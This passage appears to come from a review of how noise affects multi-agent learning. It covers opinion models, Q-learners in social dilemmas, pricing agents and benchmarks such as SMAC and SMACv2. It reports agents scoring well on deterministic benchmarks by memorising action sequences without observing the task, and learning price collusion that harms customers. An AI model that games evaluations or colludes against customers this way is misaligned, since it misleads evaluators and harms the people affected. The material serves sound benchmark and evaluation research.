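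A short calculation locates the change. Suppose each agent copies a random other agent at rate 1, and n of the N agents hold the first opinion. That number rises to n + 1 at the rate

(N − n) × (ε + n/(N − 1)),

and falls back from n + 1 to n at the rate

(n + 1) × (ε + (N − n − 1)/(N − 1)).

When ε = 1/(N − 1), the two rates are equal for every n, so in the long run every split from 0–500 to 500–0 is equally likely. Below this critical value of ε, splits near the extremes are more likely than even ones, and above it the reverse is true. For 500 agents the critical value is 1/499, which lies between the two settings in the simulations. As in Axelrod's model, the critical value falls towards zero as the population grows.

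The average share of agents holding each opinion is one half both before and after the change. This average alone, taken over many runs, would show no effect of noise, even though individual runs would look very different.

Noise has a more complicated effect when agents have fixed preferences. In *Partisan Voter Model* (Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral, 2023), half the agents mildly preferred one opinion and half the other. As the noise level changed, the distribution of opinion shares could jump from one peak to three, with the population spending time near consensus on either opinion or near an even split.

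### A threshold that does not depend on population size

In the voter model, the critical noise level depends on the population size N because copying favours neither opinion. Only chance fluctuations bring the population to agreement, and these fluctuations become relatively smaller as N grows. In models where agents systematically follow the majority, the critical noise level can stay the same as N grows.

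d'Amore, Clementi and Natale (2020), in *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions*, proved this for agents that hold one of two opinions or are undecided. In each round, every agent looks at one agent chosen at random. If it has an opinion and sees the opposite one, it becomes undecided. If it is undecided, it adopts whatever it sees. Noise makes an agent misread what it sees, with probability p for each of the two wrong readings.

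If a share u of the agents is undecided, each round multiplies the leading opinion's advantage by 1 − p + (1 − 3p)u on average. When the two opinions are almost evenly matched, u settles at one third, so the factor is 4/3 − 2p. The advantage then grows if p is below 1/6 and shrinks if p is above it, whatever the number of agents. d'Amore and colleagues proved that a large population quickly reaches near-consensus and keeps it for a long time when p is below 1/6, and that above 1/6 its majority soon stops reflecting the original one, even if everyone agreed at the start.

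Agreement can also collapse abruptly as noise increases. In the q-voter model, an agent consults q others and adopts their opinion if they are unanimous, but sometimes it ignores them and chooses independently. Starnini and colleagues report that as independent choices become more common, agreement declines gradually when q is below five but collapses suddenly when q is above five. With two opinions, the sudden collapse does not occur if the same agents are always the independent ones. Evaluators who test only a few widely spaced noise levels could mistake a sudden collapse for a gradual decline.

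### Communication errors and extreme opinions

Noise can also change which opinion a group agrees on. Turner and Smaldino (2018), in *Paths to Polarization*, simulated 100 agents in 20 close-knit clusters of five, with weak links between clusters. An agent has several opinions, each a number from −1 to 1. Agents with similar opinions attract each other, and those far enough apart repel each other. For each opinion s, the update is

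new s = s + (1 − |s|) × (average influence of neighbours + error),

where the error comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation is the noise level.

Each setting was run 100 times for 10,000 steps. When the initial opinions were moderate, between −0.5 and 0.5, the populations without noise agreed on a position near the centre. At a noise level of 0.08, most populations agreed on an extreme position. At 0.2, they tended to split into opposing camps.

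The errors are equally likely to push an opinion in either direction, but the factor (1 − |s|) makes extreme opinions harder to change. An error of 0.08 moves an opinion of 0 by 0.08 but an opinion of 0.9 by only 0.008. Agents therefore drift away from the centre more easily than they return. At moderate noise levels they stay close enough to keep attracting one another, so they drift together.

In one run at a noise level of 0.2, the group was close to consensus by step 1,000 and stayed there until step 2,000, when the program added 20 long-distance links between random agents. These links exposed agents to slightly different views, noise amplified the differences, and the group split. A test that ended at step 2,000 would have recorded a consensus.

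Noise made no difference when the initial opinions covered the full range from −1 to 1, because extremists were already present and the population always polarised to some degree. The effect of noise also depends on how agents influence each other. Turner and Smaldino note that in models where agents ignore anyone whose opinion is too different, enough noise breaks up opposing camps instead of creating them. When they ran a simulation 100 times from identical starting opinions and without communication errors, the final polarisation still varied considerably because the order of updates was random.

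### Random cycles in a shared resource

In a population that shares a resource, noise can sustain cycles that would otherwise die out. *Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues, 2026) simulates 200 agents harvesting a resource with a capacity of 1,000 units. Cooperators harvest at a rate of 0.5 and defectors at 1.5, while the resource regrows at a rate of 1. Agents tend to switch to defection when the resource is plentiful and to cooperation when it is scarce. Harvests, regrowth and changes of strategy happen at random times, so the model combines environmental noise with randomness in the agents' choices.

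In an infinite population, these fluctuations average out. The resource and the share of cooperators swing up and down as they approach an equilibrium, where the resource is at a quarter of its capacity and three quarters of the agents cooperate. In the model's equations, one swing takes about 15 units of time, and each is only about 15% as large as the one before. In the population of 200, random events keep restarting the swings, so they never die out. These events produce a fairly regular rhythm because the system resonates at its natural frequency.

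The share of cooperators varies around 75% with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, according to the linear approximation that Caruso and colleagues use. If both the population and the resource were 100 times as large, the standard deviation would be 0.7 points. Averaging many runs would hide the cycles at either size, because runs peak at different times.

Caruso and colleagues also compare the model with records of fish landings in different countries, but this evidence is weaker. In 162 of the records, the strongest rhythm has a period of about 63 years, the full length of the data, and in another 11 the period is half that. One or two cycles are too few to distinguish a recurring rhythm from a long-term trend. In addition, the researchers chose different model parameters for rich and poor countries to match the data.

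In other models, random events only add variation to the deterministic result. *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) studies two competing strategies in a population whose growth depends on how crowded it is. When the equilibrium is stable and the environment can support a large population, the number of agents using each strategy fluctuates around its deterministic value. The variance of these numbers is proportional to the environment's capacity, so quadrupling the capacity doubles the absolute fluctuations but halves them relative to population size.

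## How does noise during training change what agents learn to do together?

The simulated populations above followed the same rules throughout a run. Agents that learn can change their rules, so noise during training can leave them with different policies. They keep those policies even if an evaluator later tests them without noise. Most research on this question uses small games and Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning.

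### How Q-learning agents learn

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each observation and a column for each action. The entry Q(o, a) estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a after observation o. After each step, the agent updates the entry it has just used:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α × [(1 − γ) × r + γ × max Q(o′, b) − Q(o, a)].

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions b available at o′. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. If γ is 0, α is 0.1 and the estimate is 2, a reward of 5 raises the estimate to 2.3.

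An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated value, Q, might never discover a better one, so it has to explore. Under one common rule, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest Q. Under another, it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), so a higher β means less exploration. The same formula is used to sample a language model's tokens, with logits in place of Q and 1/T in place of β, where T is the temperature.

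Observation noise can make an agent mistake one situation for another. The agent then records the reward in the wrong row of its table, so the rows for the two situations each come to mix rewards from both.

### Two games that agents cannot tell apart

Barfuss and Mann studied two agents that face either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in each round, with equal probability. The agents observe which game they are in, but the observation is wrong with probability ν, so it is always correct at ν = 0 and uninformative at ν = 0.5. The agents have no memory and treat what they see as the truth.

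Barfuss and Mann derived equations for agents that average over infinitely many rounds before each update, instead of simulating individual rounds. For each observation, the equations use Bayes's rule to calculate the share of the time that each game produced it. They use these shares to compute the average prediction error for each action, the average value of the bracket in the update rule. They then multiply each action's probability by exp(αβ × error) and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Barfuss and Mann started the equations from 100 random pairs of policies at each noise level.

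Without noise, the agents learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and, from most starting points, to cooperate in the stag hunt. From the rest, they learn to defect in both games. A little noise lowers their rewards because they keep the same policy and sometimes defect in a stag hunt by mistake. Above a critical noise level, a new stable outcome appears in which both agents cooperate whatever they see. Each then earns an average of 5 per round, compared with roughly 2 under the old policy.

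A worked example shows where such a threshold comes from. These payoffs are illustrative, but they reproduce the pattern that Barfuss and Mann found:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone cooperator | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 0 | −2 | 7 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

Suppose an agent sees a prisoner's dilemma, its observation is wrong with probability ν, and its partner always cooperates. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the observation is right and 4 less if it is wrong, so the average gain from defecting is 2(1 − ν) − 4ν = 2 − 6ν. This is negative when ν is above 1/3, so two agents that always cooperate then have no reason to change.

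The old policy of cooperating only on seeing a stag hunt stops being the best choice at a higher noise level, when ν is above 0.42. An agent that sees a stag hunt then does better by defecting, because its partner may have seen a prisoner's dilemma and defected.

| Noise level ν | Stable policies, with average reward per round |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | Always defect (0); cooperate only on seeing a stag hunt (2.5, falling to 1.8) |
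| 0.33 to 0.42 | Always defect (0); cooperate only on seeing a stag hunt (1.8); always cooperate (5) |
| 0.42 to 0.5 | Always defect (0); always cooperate (5) |

Barfuss and Mann also found a narrow range of noise in which all three rewards were possible. Above that range, only rewards of 0 and 5 were possible. Uncertainty can therefore help agents escape a social dilemma, but some starting points still lead to constant defection.

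### When only one agent is uncertain

The benefit disappears if one agent always sees the true game. Slight noise lowers only the uninformed agent's reward. With enough noise, the uninformed agent learns to cooperate whatever it sees, while the informed agent keeps defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and earns more than 5 per round on average. In the worked example, this happens when ν exceeds 1/3. The informed agent then averages 6 per round and the uninformed agent 1.5, compared with 2.5 each without noise.

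The transition between reward levels looks discontinuous when both agents are uncertain and continuous when only one is. Barfuss and Mann leave the reason to future work, but the example suggests one. The informed agent's policy stays the same, so the uninformed agent chooses between two fixed options, and its probability of cooperating rises smoothly as the balance between them shifts toward cooperation. When both are uncertain, each agent's cooperation makes cooperating more attractive to the other, so the pair tends to switch together.

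Learning also slows near the threshold in both cases, because the options are almost equally good and each update changes the policy only slightly. A developer who trains agents for a fixed number of steps might therefore stop before their policies settle, and mistake temporary behavior for the final result.

Noise had other effects in other tasks. In a repeated penalty shoot-out, two agents settled on a policy only when they could not tell who was kicking and who was keeping goal. In another task, a single agent had to keep moving between two places without being able to observe where it was. It got stuck and earned close to the worst possible reward, −1, when it explored little, but it learned to move at random and averaged 0 when it explored more. When it could remember its last action, it earned the maximum of 1 despite exploring little. Barfuss and Mann draw no general conclusion about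 whether noise helps, because the answer depends on the environment and on what the agents can remember.

### Uncertainty about whether cooperation pays

In other games, uncertainty reduces cooperation. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses a public goods game in which two players start with four coins each. Each player either keeps its coins or contributes them to a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by f and divides it equally. A player that contributes gives up 4 coins and gets back 2f from its own contribution, whatever the other player does, so contributing raises its payoff only when f is above 2. When f is between 1 and 2, the game is a social dilemma, and when f is below 1, contributing reduces the players' combined total.

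Orzan and colleagues trained ten agents for 10,000 epochs. In each epoch, two of them played 200 rounds with a multiplier drawn at random between 0.5 and 3.5. The agents were deep Q-networks, which use a neural network (here a very small one) instead of a table of values. In the noisy condition, each agent saw the multiplier with a random error (standard deviation 2). The table below shows how often agents contributed, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is a calculated benchmark for an agent that makes the best use of its noisy reading by contributing whenever it is above 2.

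| Multiplier | Own gain from contributing | Learned, no noise | Learned, noise | Benchmark, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | −2 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | +3 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

Noise reduced contributions most where they had been common. Some of this drop was unavoidable at a multiplier of 3.5, because even the benchmark agent contributes only 77% of the time. The trained agents contributed just 40% of the time, so they also failed to make good use of the information they had. One possible reason is that noise makes the benefit of contributing hard to detect. When an agent observes a multiplier of 3.5, the true multiplier averages only about 2.3, so contributing gains it about half a coin, while its partner's choice changes the same payoff by four or five coins.

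The drop from 78% to 16% at a multiplier of 1.5 should be interpreted more cautiously, because noise may have removed a training error rather than well-founded cooperation. Contributing loses money in this game, and agents with ordinary Q-tables learned not to contribute even without noise. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the 78% may come from the neural network, which is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium, or from the training range, which contains more games that reward contributing than games in which contributions destroy value.

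Orzan and colleagues also tried to restore cooperation under noise. When agents could see whether a partner had a good reputation, contributions at a multiplier of 3.5 rose from 40% to 65%. An extra reward based on how well an agent would do against a copy of itself raised them to 78%. Contributions reached 100% when 90% of the population were agents that follow a fixed cooperative norm. But they also reached 45% at a multiplier of 0.5, where contributions lose half their value, so a higher cooperation rate is not always an improvement.

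### Why uncertainty helps in one game and hurts in another

Agents that can't tell several games apart learn to play something close to the average of those games. In the worked example, the average of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt gives each agent 5 for mutual cooperation and gives a lone defector (7 + 1) / 2 = 4, so two cooperating agents have no reason to defect. The multipliers that Orzan and colleagues used average exactly 2, so an agent with no information neither gains nor loses by contributing. In their games, noise mainly keeps agents from recognizing when contributing would raise their payoff.

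This explanation could be tested with multipliers that range from 1.5 to 4.5. Their average would be 3, so an agent that knew nothing about the current game would gain two coins by contributing. Heavy noise should then encourage cooperation even in games where contributing loses coins.

The effect also depends on the amount of noise. Barfuss and Mann found lower rewards at low noise and, from many starting points, higher rewards at high noise. A study with a single noise level could therefore have reported either result. Orzan and colleagues tested only one nonzero noise level.

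### Exploration as a source of noise

Exploration comes from an agent's policy rather than the environment, but a random exploratory move affects the other agents in the same way as action noise. Such moves can change which forms of cooperation survive training.

Geng and colleagues show this in a game whose environment responds to the players. Cooperating always costs 1. It gives the partner 5 when the environment is in a productive state and 2 when it is degraded. The environment is productive in the next round only if both agents cooperate in this one. Without exploration, sufficiently patient agents can sustain either of two cooperative rules:

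- *Cooperate only in the productive state.* This is stable if γ > c/b₁, where c is the cost and b₁ is the benefit in the productive state.
- *Always cooperate.* This is stable if γ > c/(b₁ − b₂), where b₂ is the benefit in the degraded state.

With a discount factor of 0.999, as in the simulations, both conditions hold easily. But by the exact conditions that Geng and colleagues derive, exploration makes the first rule unstable at rates above about 0.0007, while the second remains stable up to about 0.84.

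At an exploration rate of 0.01, each agent takes the action with the lower estimated value in 0.5% of rounds. Under the first rule, one such defection degrades the environment, and both agents then defect until they happen to cooperate in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds on average. An agent in the degraded state can do better by always cooperating. It loses 1 point per round but has a 0.5% chance that its partner also cooperates, which restores the productive state. Restoring that state is worth about 660 points in discounted future payoffs, so the expected gain is 3.3 points. Agents that learn this end up cooperating in both states.

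In the simulations, agents began by defecting everywhere, and their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01. They consistently learned to cooperate in both states. Because the final exploration rate was well above 0.0007, the more fragile rule could not have lasted.

The same thing happens in a repeated game without a changing environment. Grim trigger, which defects permanently after a single defection, becomes unstable at an exploration rate of about 0.0007 when the benefit of cooperation is 5 and the cost is 1. Win-stay, lose-shift, which can recover from the mistakes that undermine tit-for-tat, remains stable up to a rate of about 0.44.

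Exploration can also end cooperation that depends on inaccurate value estimates. In a one-shot game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, defecting is always better, yet Q-learners with optimistic initial estimates can keep cooperating if they explore less than about 29% of the time. They rarely try defecting while cooperating. When both switch to defecting, their estimate of its value falls quickly while their estimate for cooperating hardly changes, so they switch back. With more exploration, they update both estimates often enough to learn that defecting is better.

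### Pricing agents and changes in demand

For two competing sellers, cooperation means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Simulated Q-learners can learn to do this without communicating, which economists call algorithmic collusion. Early experiments used markets with constant demand. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) let demand switch at random between low and high. Two agents sold identical products, so whichever charged less took the whole market. Before setting a price, each agent saw the current demand and the previous round's prices. Their joint profit was highest at a price of 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high.

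The agents adapted to the shocks differently depending on how much they valued the future. The table shows the most common pattern in 1,000 simulations at each of two discount factors. Profits are percentages of the most the two sellers could earn together.

| Discount factor | Share of simulations | Price, low demand | Price, high demand | Profit | Profit with constant demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
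| 0.96 | 49% | 2.66 | 2.66 | 81% | 85% |
| 0.76 | 49% | 2.11 | 1.05 | 40% | 53% |

The patient agents charged one price regardless of demand and lost little profit compared with agents in constant markets. The less patient agents charged less when demand was high, which is when a seller gains most from undercutting its rival. The lower price reduces the incentive to undercut. Their pricing is collusion only in a loose sense, because undercutting would still have raised a seller's profit about 55% of the time.

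Lower prices in good times also depend on both agents seeing the demand. If only one sees it, the other mistakes its price cuts for attempts to win customers and retaliates. The resulting price wars spread to periods of low demand, and both agents end up charging low prices throughout. Ye describes earlier work by Calvano and colleagues in which collusion can survive when neither agent sees the shocks. As in the games that Barfuss and Mann studied, cooperation can survive uncertainty that both agents share, but one-sided uncertainty undermines it.

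What the agents learn also depends on what they remember. In the main simulations, they remembered the last prices but not the accompanying demand. When Ye let them remember both and made exploration decline more slowly, the most common pattern, found in 57% of simulations, was to charge more when demand was high. An evaluator who changed only the agents' memory could therefore reach a different conclusion about how they respond to demand.

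### When a learned policy moves to a new market

All these studies measured behaviour among agents that had learned together. In their review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point to an experiment that tested agents with partners they had not trained with. In that experiment, reported in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learning sellers until their prices settled, then paired sellers from different runs. Some runs differed only in their random seed, and others in market features such as costs or product quality.

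Collusion consistently broke down. The sellers fell back to roughly competitive prices, even when the market was the same and only the partner had changed. Each seller had learned to respond to the habits of its training partner. Playing more rounds with fixed policies did not restore collusion. Letting the sellers learn again did, but it took so many rounds that Eschenbaum and colleagues consider it impractical in a real market.

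The next experiment hid the rival's prices, so each seller could respond only to its own last price. Sellers trained this way could still collude with unfamiliar partners in some of the markets tested. With less information, they had to learn simpler patterns that did not depend on one partner's behaviour.

Eschenbaum and colleagues cite earlier work on deep reinforcement learning in which randomness in the environment did not necessarily prevent this kind of overfitting. Their own market was deterministic, so they did not test whether adding noise during training would have helped. Their experiment does show that two agents' success in a test may depend on having trained together, which an evaluator can check by swapping partners between runs.

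### From small games to large models

These games make it possible to trace exactly how noise changes what agents learn, but the numerical results depend heavily on details, even the version of Q-learning. Barfuss and Mann's equations describe agents that collect many rounds of experience before each update, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates after every round. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, compared the two in a prisoner's dilemma. The equations for averaged experience predicted that the agents would settle within a few hundred steps. In one run of ordinary Q-learning, the agents appeared to cooperate stably for about two million steps, then stopped and eventually began to oscillate between cooperation and defection.

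If a change in the update schedule can have that effect, a critical noise level from one of these games is weak evidence about large language models. A language model has no table of estimates. It learns from huge amounts of text and many kinds of tasks, and it may already have conventions for dealing with mistakes before it plays a game. It can also read a description of the environment that warns of errors, whereas a Q-learner has to discover them from its rewards.

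The link to commercial software is also uncertain. Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing, and they cite simulations in which sellers that explored enough did not collude. But they also cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors after both adopted pricing software. Raised prices therefore occur outside simulations too, though this doesn't show that the software learned as the simulated sellers did.

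The direction of some effects more plausibly carries over. Huang, Cao and Wang (2020), in *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games*, used a different learning method and larger groups in changing environments. Compared with two fixed decision rules, learning increased cooperation when the dilemma was weak and reduced it when the dilemma was strong. This fits the results above, where uncertainty helps or hurts depending on the payoffs, but the evidence still comes from small games.

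To find out whether training noise has such effects on a large model, developers would have to train copies of it at different noise levels and compare them under the same test conditions. Testing one finished model at several noise levels measures only how well its existing policy performs at each level.

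## Can agents score well on a deterministic benchmark without looking at it?

Pricing agents that trained together learned behavior that worked only with each other. Agents can fit a deterministic environment just as closely, to the point where they no longer need to observe it. An open-loop policy chooses actions using only the agent's identity and the current step, while a closed-loop policy uses observations.

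On the lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, "take ten tons every month" is an open-loop rule and "take a tenth of the current stock" is a closed-loop rule. Both sustain the same catch there, but only the closed-loop rule also works if the lake starts with 98 tons.

### Why a fixed sequence can be optimal

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) point out in *SMACv2* that some open-loop joint policy is optimal whenever the starting state and the dynamics are deterministic. The total reward then depends only on the action sequence, G(a₀, a₁, …, a_T), where each a contains one action per agent. If the agents follow closed-loop policies, which may be random, their expected reward is an average of G over the sequences they might produce. At least one of those sequences must earn as much as the average or more. The agents can therefore do at least as well without observations if each memorises its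 own part of that sequence and chooses its actions by timestep.

The argument holds only if any opponents built into the test are also deterministic. Agents that watch carefully can earn the same high score as agents that play a memorised sequence, so the score doesn't show whether agents have memorised anything. For example, two tit-for-tat players in a noiseless prisoner's dilemma make the same moves as two programs that always cooperate. Hiding part of the state doesn't help, because agents that play a memorised sequence don't need the hidden information.

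### Memorised Atari games

The problem first became obvious in single-agent tests. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing learning algorithms. The original console had no source of random numbers, so in almost all of these games the same actions always lead to the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe the Brute, a program some of them wrote to exploit this. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It only needs to try each branch once, because a second attempt would give the same result. In a 2015 comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

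Machado and colleagues proposed a form of action noise called sticky actions, in which the environment repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 at every time step instead of carrying out the new one. Each change of action then has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, so a memorised sequence with ten changes has only a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of staying on schedule. An agent that watches the screen loses much less. Many Atari agents choose an action once every four frames, and the chance that a new choice takes effect in none of them is 0.4% (0.25⁴).

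The table compares the Brute with a deep Q-network after 50 million frames of play. Each figure is an average score.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | Deep Q-network, no noise | Deep Q-network, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
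| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

A third method, which learns from hand-designed features of the screen, lost at most 19% of its score in any game. The Brute ranked first of the three in Asterix and Space Invaders without noise, but last in all five games with sticky actions.

Other kinds of randomness work less well than sticky actions. Some researchers started each game with a random number of idle steps, but Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still perform well, since everything after the start is deterministic. In Freeway, the idle steps make no difference. Replacing some actions with random ones defeats memorisation, but it can also lower the scores of agents that respond to what is on the screen. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump can send the player off the pyramid, whereas an agent with sticky actions usually has time to cancel a move before it reaches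 the edge.

A noiseless test can also favour the less robust of two agents. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who compared a memorising agent with one trained under random disturbances. The second agent scored lower in the deterministic games but was more robust to several kinds of noise.

### Fighting by the clock in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of agents fights a battle against the built-in AI of the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near that unit. SMAC became the most popular benchmark for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and by 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most of its maps. But on each map, the same units always start in the same positions.

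Ellis and colleagues used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train agents that received only their own identity and the timestep. During training, the algorithms could still use the full state of the battle to estimate how well the team was doing, as they normally do, but the agents could not use it to choose actions.

With MAPPO, the clock-only agents performed as well as fully informed ones on bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z. On two harder maps they won less often than informed agents but still had high win rates. Ellis and colleagues tried QMIX only on the maps where clock-only MAPPO had fallen short, and it succeeded on some of them. The clock-only approach failed entirely on only four maps, including one where six units have to block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers.

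Success in this test is more informative than failure. On the map 2c_vs_64zg, clock-only MAPPO learned nothing while clock-only QMIX did well, so a failure may come from the algorithm rather than the map. The last four maps may have winning sequences that neither algorithm found.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues examined what fully informed agents had learned. They used teams trained with QMIX, which estimates a joint Q-value, the reward that the whole team can expect from its current situation and actions. They blanked out some or all of the features describing the battle, then trained a new model to predict the Q-values from what was left. Even with every feature blanked out and only the timestep remaining, the model's error was just 5–10% of the average Q-value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

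This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the first test. A team that watched closely and corrected every deviation would also keep its battles on a predictable course, so its Q-values would also track the time step.

### What SMACv2 randomises

To make observations necessary, Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2, which changes each battle before it starts:

- The program draws the units on each team at random from three types.
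- It places the agents' units at random on one side of the map with the enemy mirroring them, or puts them in the centre with enemies on all four diagonals.

SMACv2 also gives each unit type its true sight and attack ranges (with a minimum attack range), whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all types.

Clock-only agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new SMACv2 maps. In the value-prediction test, blanking out all features raised the error by at most 7% of the average Q-value on the SMAC maps tested, but by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps.

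Informed agents also did worse in the new battles. Their win rates were very low when the enemy had more units, especially with 20 units against 23. The new battles showed differences between algorithms that near-perfect scores had hidden. QMIX clearly beat MAPPO on two maps and usually learned faster on the others, while QPLEX, a more elaborate relative of QMIX, did worse than QMIX on several. This ranking is provisional because each result comes from three seeds and MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training ended.

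SMACv2 puts its randomness mainly at the start of the battle, so an agent might be able to plan from its first observation and ignore all later ones if the battle then unfolds predictably. Memorising a plan for every start would be impractical, since a five-unit team has 3⁵ = 243 possible line-ups and the starting positions also vary. A clock-only test cannot detect a policy that relies on the first observation alone, because the test hides every observation.

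An optional setting randomizes which enemies each agent can see during the battle. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it within range, but each teammate has a probability p of being able to see that enemy, drawn once and then fixed. This creates what Ellis and colleagues call meaningful partial observability, where one agent knows something relevant to another's choice that the other cannot work out alone. The algorithms came close to solving some maps at p = 1, but they struggled at p = 0 and had similar results at p = 0.5.

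Good results on SMAC do not always carry over to SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports this for its own method and attributes it partly to how little agents need observations in SMAC. However, the method's SMACv2 runs were far shorter than those of the algorithms it was compared with, so the benchmark may not be the whole explanation.

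### Adjustable noise in MessySMAC

SMACv2 replaced the original maps, so its results cannot show how noise alone affects the original battles. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduces MessySMAC, which keeps those maps and adds two adjustable disturbances. MessySMAC flips the sign of an agent's measurements with probability φ. It also makes the team act at random for K steps before the agents take over, while the enemy can already attack.

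Without noise, MAPPO won at least 60% of battles on five of the six maps and had the highest win rate of the six algorithms on two. With φ at 15% and K at 10, it made notable progress on only one map. AERIAL, the algorithm Phan and colleagues proposed, came first or joint first on four maps without noise and first on all six with noise. Every algorithm's average win rate fell as φ or K increased.

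Phan and colleagues attribute MAPPO's decline to training with the true state, which the agents cannot see when they act. In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and two agents can listen for it. Each hears the correct side 85% of the time. If both agents open the safe door they earn 20 points, if both open the tiger's door they lose 50, and if both listen again they lose 2. Suppose the tiger is on the right, but one agent hears it on the left and the other on the right. A training method that uses the true state assigns a value of 20 to opening the left door. Given only what the agents heard, however, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening the same door earns them (20 − 50)/2 = −15 on average, which is worse than the −2 for listening again.

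In a four-step version of the game, the algorithms that trained on the true state learned to open a door immediately and averaged about −15. AERIAL, which trains on the agents' memories instead, averaged about 0. The best possible average is 4.8.

### Do newer benchmarks require agents to look?

Agents that learn together can even score well without a clock. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which four agents each choose an action and try to predict the others' choices. Normally, each agent sees what its two neighbours did in the previous step. Agents that saw nothing still scored about 9 by settling on fixed patterns of actions, compared with 9.6 to 10 for agents that could see. When fixed programs replaced two of the agents, every type of agent scored between 4 and 5.

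The same learning methods did better when the task required agents to observe and remember. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two programs that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to recognise and predict the cycle, agents without memory did worse, and agents that saw nothing failed.

In a later, larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined trained agents in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. They checked whether agents with memory scored higher than agents without it, and whether one agent's private information helped to predict another's actions. The benchmarks include SMAX, a faster version of SMAC; MPE, in which simple particles move around and communicate; and MaBrax, in which agents control different parts of a robot's body.

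| Benchmark | Scenarios where memory helps | Scenarios where a teammate's information predicts actions |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, including all nine original SMAC maps. This is consistent with the clock-only results, because an agent can use memory simply to count steps, which is all an open-loop policy needs. Teammates' private information predicted actions on two thirds of the SMACv2-style maps, the same share as on the original maps, even though the SMACv2-style maps were supposed to make that information more important. In the earlier paper, Tessera and colleagues also found that observations shaped actions only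 moderately on a SMACv2-style map. Knowing an agent's observation removed about 22% of the maximum possible uncertainty about its action, compared with 69% in the card game Hanabi.

These audits show what particular algorithms learned, which may differ from what a benchmark requires. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own, so memory should help, and a stronger algorithm might use it. The measures also detect statistical association rather than cause.

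In the later audit, Tessera and colleagues tested observation noise directly by adding random errors to what agents saw in two MPE tasks. Scores fell further in the task where actions depended more on current observations. An agent that ignores its observations is unaffected by errors in them, so if observation noise leaves a score unchanged, the agents may be coping well with the noise or may be ignoring their observations.

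### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two agents prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen that both can see in full. Agents that train together often fail with partners from other training runs. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that this happens mainly because a new partner moves a little differently, which leads to situations the agent has never seen. Researchers had previously treated it as a failure of coordination.

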